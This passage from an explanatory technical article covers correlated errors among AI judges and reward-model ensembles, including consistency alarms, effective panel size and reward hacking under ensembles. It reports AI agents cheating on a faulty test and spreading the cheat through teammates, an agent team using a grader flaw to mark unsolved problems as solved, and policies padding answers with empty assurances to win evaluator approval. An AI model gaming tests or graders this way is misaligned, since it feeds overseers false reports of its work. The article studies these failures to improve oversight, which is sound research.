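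A larger or more consistent cartel can control the weighted vote. Suppose five honest evaluators are right 80% of the time, and four others follow an irrelevant cue 90% of the time. The strength of each group's pattern is the sum of $(2\pi-1)^2$ over its members, where $\pi$ is how often a member matches the truth (for the honest group) or the cue (for the cartel). This gives 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 for the honest group and 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 for the cartel. The weighted vote therefore follows the cartel and is right half the time, whereas a simple majority would be right 74% of the time. A developer could tell from the covariances that there were two groups, but not which one was tracking the truth.

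Impossible results can also reveal that evaluators' errors are dependent. In the arithmetic example, a method that assumes independent errors put the Mistral model's accuracy on correct solutions at 103.6%. The true figure was 97.7%, and the models' errors were only slightly correlated. Corrada-Emmanuel reports another test in which correlated classifiers produced an imaginary number. The independence assumption failed on these tests, but it can also fail when the result is possible. For example, the evaluators who follow confident wording produce a plausible 80% even though their errors are dependent.

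### What disagreement can prove

The rate at which two evaluators agree can limit the range of their possible average accuracy, even without assuming independence. If they disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and on a yes-or-no question exactly one is. Two evaluators who agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions must have an average accuracy between 16% and 84%. The lower figure applies if they are wrong whenever they agree, and the upper one if they are right whenever they agree. If we assume that they are independent, equally accurate and better than chance, their accuracy must be 80%. Without these assumptions, full agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 0% to 100%.

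Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, turns this asymmetry into a general method for finding every combination of scores that is logically possible given the evaluators' responses. The simplest version uses only how often each evaluator gave each answer.

Suppose a test has ten questions, and the right answer is yes for six and no for four. One judge said yes four times and no six times. If $x$ of the yes verdicts were right, the other $4-x$ fell on questions whose answer is no, so the judge got the remaining $x$ no questions right. The total score is $2x$, which can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. A second judge, who said yes seven times and no three times, can only have scored 3, 5, 7 or 9.

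Nobody knows how many of the right answers are yes, so the method repeats this calculation for every possible number. A user sets a minimum, for example that every judge must be right on more than 70% of the yes questions and more than 70% of the no questions. The method raises an alarm if no possible answer key lets all the judges meet this minimum, because at least one of them must have failed it.

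The two judges in the example would set off this alarm. The first said yes only four times and so can be more than 70% right on yes questions only if there are at most five of them. The second said no only three times, so the same standard allows at most four no questions. That makes at most nine questions, but the test has ten.

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark for AI judges. In each comparison, a judge decides whether model A's answer is better, model B's is better, or they tie. One judge was GPT-4 and the other was a vote among the benchmark's authors:

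| Judge | A better | B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

There are 351 ways to divide 25 right answers among the three options. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any minimum above 46% would set off the alarm, but these counts don't support that figure. Suppose the right answer was A in 6 cases, B in 15 and a tie in 4. The benchmark's authors could then have been right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. Both would be at least two-thirds right on every kind of case, so only a minimum above two-thirds sets off the alarm.

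This makes the alarm considerably weaker in practice. The demonstration used the majority view of human experts as its gold labels. Measured against those labels, the benchmark's authors were right on only 25% of the cases where A was better, and GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties. Both judges therefore fell below a minimum accuracy of 50% in at least one category, but an alarm set at that level would not have gone off.

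Even when the alarm goes off, it cannot identify the judge at fault, because that depends on which answer key is assumed. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), a shorter paper by Corrada-Emmanuel, also notes that counting answers misses some conflicts. Two judges might each say yes to half of a test but disagree on every question. Their totals are identical, so the simple alarm stays off, although their accuracies must add up to 100%. A fuller version of the alarm compares the judges question by question and would catch this.

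The alarm also assumes that each question has a right answer. If people reasonably differ about which of two poems is better, there may be no right answer for the judges to get wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers who build an answer key from human experts who disagree should report the highest accuracy that the disagreements allow. For example, MT-Bench's experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If each question has a right answer, at least one expert is wrong in every disagreement, so the average accuracy of two experts who agree at that rate is at most 90%.

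Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarm to a smoke alarm, which detects a problem without finding its cause. But this alarm responds only to disagreement between the two judges, so if developers trained them to give the same verdicts, it would not go off even if both had learned the same mistake.

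## How independent human and AI evaluators are in practice

With enough gold labels, researchers can check directly how often evaluators make the same mistakes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that AI judges make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent, even when different companies built them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two evaluators can agree often without either of them reading anything. Suppose each accepts 90 of 100 answers, and their verdicts match on 86. If both had accepted 90% at random, their verdicts would still have matched on about 82, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

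$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.22$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. If each response in a comparison is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's evaluators corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but works with any number of evaluators, even if some skip questions. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

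Both statistics measure repeatability, the extent to which another evaluator of the same kind would give the same labels. Like raw agreement, they do not measure whether the labels are correct.

People agree only moderately about AI outputs. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Agreement on exact ratings tends to be lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared each person's ratings of essays, answers and dialogues with the rounded average of the other raters' scores. On six datasets, they matched 51% to 73% of the time.

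An AI judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may be a fair substitute for one person, but if nine such judges tend to make the same mistakes, they may still be a poor substitute for nine people.

### The effective number of evaluators

To measure shared mistakes, record a 1 for each question a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right, then correlate these records between judges. If $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average error is

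$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\big)$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to a panel of nine AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.391. The panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and no panel, however large, can exceed 1/0.391, or 2.56.

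These judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. At that error rate, a correlation of 0.391 means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong 59% of the time.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. From each dataset, Kohli took 1,000 items that had each been labelled by 100 people, and used the majority label as the gold label. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better.

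| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted majority accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

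The majority vote did about as well as the best judge on MNLI and worse on the other three datasets. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel made the majority vote more accurate.

Even unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would be under the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong.

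Some questions are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even if judges share no bias. Some of the "errors" were also defensible. On the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli also built human disagreement into the prediction for independent judges, and this explained at most about a third of the shortfall on any of the three datasets.

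Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the options or the amount of randomness in the judges' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes conditionally independent errors, did slightly worse than a simple majority on MNLI. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires gold labels, raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 points. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench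 but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. If nearly every judge picks the same wrong answer, no reasonable set of weights will recover the right one.

For people, Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that for the models. This estimate is based on ten labels per item, drawn from the pooled labels of the 100 people, rather than nine. With nine, the same correlations give 3.9 to 5.5. The comparison also favours people because the gold label is their own majority view, so any mistake that most of them share counts as the right answer.

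A larger panel does not solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same three datasets and found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. The panel's vote shares matched those of the 100 people about as closely as the vote shares of two to four randomly chosen people would, and adding unlimited similar judges would barely improve the match.

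Choosing judges for their differences helps a little. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker, less redundant ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but finding the right replacements required human labels.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Shared mistakes are common beyond these datasets too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Errors in the answer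 keys may explain part of this, because strong models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge tended to grade models weaker than itself too high, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, and to grade stronger models too low.

For example, suppose a judge is 80% accurate and a model is 60% accurate. If both are wrong on 18% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts the 58% that both get right plus another 11%, for a grade of 69%. If a 90% accurate model and the judge are both wrong on 8% of the questions, and again give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the model's grade is 78% plus 5%, or 83%. The second model is 30 points more accurate than the first, but its grade is only 14 points higher.

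*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity between models with a statistic that resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies. Among 130 models, the more capable ones tended to be more similar beyond that chance level, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend.

Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Using a judge from another company therefore may not remove favouritism if the two models resemble each other.

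Different kinds of AI judge can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with three language models that reason before answering, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the 84 verdicts where one decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Combining the judges' verdicts never gave a clear improvement over the most accurate judge.

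The human raters had disagreed with each other about most of Jev's confident errors. The judges also worked from rewritten rubrics, which may have left out conventions that the raters followed, so the shared "errors" could come partly from missing instructions. That would make them easier to fix, but another judge with the same instructions still would not reveal them.

### Why panels can still be worth using

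The best-known case for panels is Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three small models from different companies and compared the panel's verdicts with human judgements of whether an answer matched a reference. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human verdicts on three sets of questions:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
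|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average of the three panel members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725.

Verga's team reported each judge's results separately, and the panel narrowly beat its best member on two of the three datasets. Kohli is therefore mistaken in reconciling the two studies by saying that Verga's team compared the panel with the average judge. The tasks probably explain more of the difference in results. Verga's judges were given the correct answer, so many of their mistakes may have been individual slips, which a vote can remove. Kohli's judges had to work out the answer themselves and often made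 the same mistakes.

A panel can also reduce the effect of each model's preference for its own outputs. On one set of questions in the study by Verga and colleagues, the models' scores were most inflated when they judged themselves. A developer with no gold labels does not know which judge is best, so a panel that does better than its average member is still useful. These are reasons to use a few different judges, but they don't justify treating a unanimous verdict as almost certainly correct.

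### How many gold labels a judge can replace

Developers with some gold labels can use them to correct an AI judge's bias. The judge grades a model on thousands of questions, a person checks a small sample, and the developer adjusts the grade by the average difference. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting, the number of gold labels needed for a given precision is multiplied by

$$1 - \rho^2$$

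where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The judge can therefore never save more than half of the gold labels.

On yes-or-no questions, a judge that relies on its own answers rejects the model's answer whenever the two differ. One of the two answers must then be wrong. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the wrong answer is at least as likely to be the judge's, so at most half of the judge's rejections are correct.

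Shared errors further limit how many gold labels a judge can replace. If the judge and the model are both 90% accurate and never wrong on the same question, the judge reduces the number of gold labels needed from 1,000 to 556, but only to 802 if they share half of their errors. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, judges rarely reduced the number needed by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

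The paper also shows that a judge can agree with gold labels at a high rate and still give badly biased grades. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions and marks answers correct when they match its own. It grades two models that are right wherever it is right. The first is 85% accurate, so it differs from the judge on 5% of questions and gets a grade of 95%. The second is 95% accurate, so it differs on 15% and gets 85%. The judge's verdicts match the gold verdicts on 80% of each model's answers, but it ranks the less accurate model higher.

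These limits matter most for new models, which are often better than any available judge. They also apply to a panel's majority verdict if the panel is no more accurate than the model.

### Errors that spread by contact

The judges in these studies worked separately. AI agents often work in teams and read each other's output, which can lead them to make the same errors even if they would have behaved differently alone.

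In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass a test and to report tasks they could not complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

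Some of this may be because agents thought cheating was allowed. Telling lone agents that code counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests was enough to make 44% of them cheat. The record also showed agents how to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, this happened on only one of the two problems Vaid used there, and on the other all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

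In a Google DeepMind experiment described by the newsletter Import AI (2026), a team of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the team's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

Agents that copy a cheat might already have been looking for one. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about agents that shared exploits on a message board, since they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for a cheat. This objection is weaker for Vaid's results, because in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat and controlled what each group saw.

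Vaid's agents were writing programs, not judging them, so the results are only indirect evidence about evaluators, but they are a good reason to collect each judge's verdict before showing it anyone else's. Agents were also less able to correct each other when the record marked a cheat as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 82% of agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted.

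## Training against several reward models at once

A response that exploits one reward model's mistake may score badly with another. Developers can therefore fit several reward models to the labels and train the policy on a combination of their scores. Such a group is an ensemble. If its $k$ members give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with mean $\bar r$, three common combinations are

$$\bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

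The second trusts only the most pessimistic member. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with $\lambda$ setting its size. Suppose five reward models score four responses to the same prompt, and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Response | True value | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Exploits one model | 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.80 |
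| Unusually good answer | 2 | 3.0, 1.0, 2.5, 0.5, 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Exploits all five | 0 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.1, 2.2, 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.20 |

The mean ranks the response that one model overrates above the sound answer, and the two cautious rules correct this. However, the minimum also ranks the unusually good answer below the sound one. All three rules give first place to the response that every model overrates.

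The members' scores must also be comparable. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't affect its Bradley–Terry fit. It doesn't change how the mean ranks responses either, but a model with a very low constant would always supply the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

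### Making the members different

An ensemble is useful only if its models differ. The simplest way to make them differ is to fine-tune the same pretrained model several times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Repeating the pretraining with different seeds gives more variety but takes much more compute. Developers can also vary the preference data or start from models of different families.

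Running several large models for every response also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that need less, such as putting several output layers on one shared network or averaging the members' weights into a single model. Sharing more of the network saves compute but limits how much the members can differ.

Reward models trained on the same labels can still differ if they start from different pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". The researchers found a similar difference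 across ten leading reward models and traced it to the pretrained models. An ensemble of Llama models with different seeds would probably keep the Llama bias, while a mixed ensemble would partly average it out. Reward models also slightly favour text from their own base model or its family, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025).

### The first experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues had used to measure reward hacking. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels. The ensemble had five much smaller members, which differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human evaluators.

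The first test used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell eventually when the members' scores were averaged, but not under the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent the fall. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

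Ensembles looked close to a solution in this experiment, where the gold labels came from another reward model and the added errors were random. The experiment therefore did not include the systematic mistakes that human evaluators make.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out summary comparisons, the 25 reward models of the largest size were about equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

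They disagreed much more about which summary was best. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 2.63, and models from different runs scored them 2.35. Models that share a pretraining run therefore fail to detect part of each other's overestimates.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave better results. When they used the mean score to pick the best of 64 summaries, their picks beat the starting model's summaries 90.0% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models. Unlike in Coste and colleagues' results, the mean usually did at least as well as the cautious rules.

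The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. On a chat task with the smallest reward models, the larger reward model gave the trained policies these average scores:

| Weight of KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | Five pretraining seeds, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

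A strong penalty made the three almost equal. With a weaker penalty, the policy trained against the more varied ensemble took longer to get worse, but eventually did. The true decline may have been steeper than measured, because the larger reward model used as the judge had learned from the same preference data. The researchers saw more reward hacking when they used a separate language model as the judge.

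They then looked for habits that all the ensemble's members rewarded, and found that the ensemble did not prevent them. The chat policy began to write lists in roughly half of its answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists and evaluators had preferred those no more often than others. On another task, summaries doubled in length. On a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers.

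The lists are the most troubling case because the labels did not favour them. Lists were rare in the data, so the labels provided little evidence about how to score answers full of them, and the reward models extrapolated to those answers in much the same way. Training reward models with different seeds helps only where it makes them extrapolate differently.

### Shared and private errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what an ensemble can and cannot remove. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$ gives a response the score

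$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ an error that all judges share and $u_j$ an error private to judge $j$. All these errors are independent of each other and average zero over the candidate responses. Errors that a judge makes equally on every response to a prompt don't matter here, since they cannot change which response wins.

With $J$ judges, the error of the mean score is $c$ plus the average of the private errors. Its variance, and the expected variance of the scores across judges, are

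$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = V_{\text{shared}} + \frac{V_{\text{private}}}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,V_{\text{private}}$$

Averaging reduces only the private part, and disagreement measures only the private part. Take two panels of four judges, in which every judge has a total error variance of 1:

| Panel | Shared variance | Private variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
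|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Mostly private errors | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The first panel has a quarter as much disagreement as the second, but its mean score has more than twice the error variance, so a developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

Analysing the scores alone cannot reveal the error that all the judges share, for the same reason that labels cannot separate a goal from a systematic error. If every judge scores long answers half a point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if the judges were accurate and long answers were worth half a point more. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding the shared error requires either outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption about the errors.

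Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from their mean, protects against large errors specific to individual models. Neither method changes how the ensemble ranks two responses that differ only in the error all the models share.

### More members with the same bias

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result for the trained policy. Suppose a developer draws $n$ reward models independently from the same training process, for example by changing the seed, and all their scores are bounded. Let $\bar r$ now be the expected score over all the reward models that process could produce. If a policy maximises the mean of the $n$ scores minus a KL penalty, then as $n$ grows, its average true reward approaches that of the best penalised policy for $\bar r$. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times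 as many reward models.

If $\bar r$ equals the true reward, the ensemble approaches the true optimum. If every member tends to overrate the same thing, the ensemble approaches the optimum for the biased reward.

In the earlier example with rare harmful responses, whose true reward was −1, a reward model that scored them at 2 produced a policy that was harmful 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. If instead each reward model independently has an even chance of scoring them at 2 or at −4, the scores are correct on average, but a single reward model still produces that policy half the time. Averaging five reward models produces it only if all five score the harmful responses at 2, which has a probability of 1 in 32. In every other case, less than 0.1% of the output is harmful. But if the training process always produces reward models that score harmful responses at 2, the policy is still harmful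 98% of the time, however many are averaged.

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate is also of little use for estimating how many members a developer needs, because the constant in front can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, as in the bound for a single reward model.

### Choosing the best of K candidates

Even a small error in the mean score can matter when a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab bound the resulting loss in quality. Let $q$ be a response's true quality and $z$ the error of its mean score. If response $a$ has the highest mean score but response $b$ has the highest quality, then $q_a + z_a \ge q_b + z_b$, so the loss $q_b - q_a$ is at most $z_a - z_b$. The loss therefore cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates minus the smallest.

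If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the largest of $K$ errors is on average at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, and the smallest is at least minus that amount. The expected regret, meaning the loss compared with the best of the $K$ candidates, is therefore at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.5. Four judges then have $v = 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625$. For 32 candidates, $\ln K$ is 3.47 and the bound is 4.16. The last column below gives the exact expected regret if quality and error are also normally distributed and independent, and quality has a standard deviation of 1:

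| Judges | $v$ | Bound on regret | Regret in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 5.27 | 0.61 |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 4.16 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.72 | 0.38 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 2.63 | 0.22 |

Four independent judges do better than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.5. Increasing the number of candidates $K$ from 32 to 1,024 multiplies the bound by only 1.41, because the bound grows with $\sqrt{\ln K}$ and $\ln K$ doubles.

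The bound is very loose, as the last two columns show. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, and average regret never exceeded 12% of the bound. A more serious limit is that the errors must keep the same modest tails throughout the search. Each new candidate may depend on earlier scores only if this condition still holds. A policy in training can move towards responses that violate the condition, so the slow growth with $K$ can't be relied on in reinforcement learning.

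### Tests with real judges

Afrin and Shihab also tested every combination of five public reward models on school mathematics problems. A small language model generated 32 candidate answers to each problem, and about 3% of them were correct. Using the mean of all five scores, they picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems. A perfect judge would have done so for 36.7%, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate.

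The full panel picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The evidence that it reduced overestimation of the chosen answers was clearer. Taking the minimum score, penalising disagreement and two more elaborate rules all did about as well as the plain mean, and the differences could have been due to chance. There were so few correct answers to find that the test could have missed a modest advantage.

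In another of their tests, four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the researchers estimated the judges' errors by comparing their scores with those of another reward model, which makes its own mistakes. When that model underrates a response, all four judges seem to overrate it, so the model's own errors look like errors that the judges share.

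Their proposed remedy is to use two outside quality checks. Suppose the checks report $q + \eta_1$ and $q + \eta_2$. Measure one judge's error against the first check and another's against the second, then compute the covariance of the results. If the two checks' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, they drop out:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

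where $e_j$ is judge $j$'s total error. In a simulation where the mean score's true error variance was 0.625, a single noisy check gave an estimate of 1.626, and two checks gave 0.623.

Suitable checks are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both models had measured quality with independent errors, their scores should not have been negatively correlated, so at least one was probably measuring something else. A program that checks answers exactly is more trustworthy, but few open-ended tasks have one.

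The method also needs a lot of data to give a guarantee. In a test on mathematics that used 80 pairs of responses and the known answers as one check, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. None of the 855 calculated limits was tighter than the limit already implied by the range of the scores. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

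### A panel that ended in the same collapse

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a panel under long training. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In the basic version, the policy being trained was also the evaluator.

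At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with the correct answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer again and again.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother during training, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The policy had found forms of argument that most of the evaluators accepted.

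A single evaluator that gave "Yes" a very low probability would have reduced the reward considerably. If three evaluators had given "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth 1%, the average logarithm would have been the same as if all four had given it about 31%. So the collapse is hard to attribute to one evaluator being fooled. But the evidence comes from a single task and fairly small models, and the researchers did not test using the lowest score as the reward.

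Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when AI judges tend to reject a certain kind of correct answer, a policy trained on their verdicts learns to withhold such answers, even if it could produce them. Using a jury of judges does not remove the problem.

Rentschler and Roberts found that giving an evaluator some of the right answers helped more than adding evaluators. When they returned to the single evaluator and included the right answer in its prompt for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed high. With right answers for only 1% of the questions, accuracy was slightly lower but did not collapse.

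Surprisingly, 1% was enough, even though empty assurances could still earn a higher reward on the other 99%. The logarithm may partly explain this. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward, while a fall from 90% to 0.01%, when the evaluator detects a wrong answer, lowers it by about 9. One such loss cancels nearly a hundred of the small gains. If this explanation is right, training with a reward based only on yes-or-no verdicts would require right answers for a larger share of the questions.

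## Rewarding agreement when no correct answer is available

A policy can also serve as its own panel. If nobody has the right answers to a set of questions, a developer can ask the policy each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a training method on this idea. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the method can train on the questions of a test without their answers. For each question it works as follows:

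1. Sample 64 responses from the current policy.
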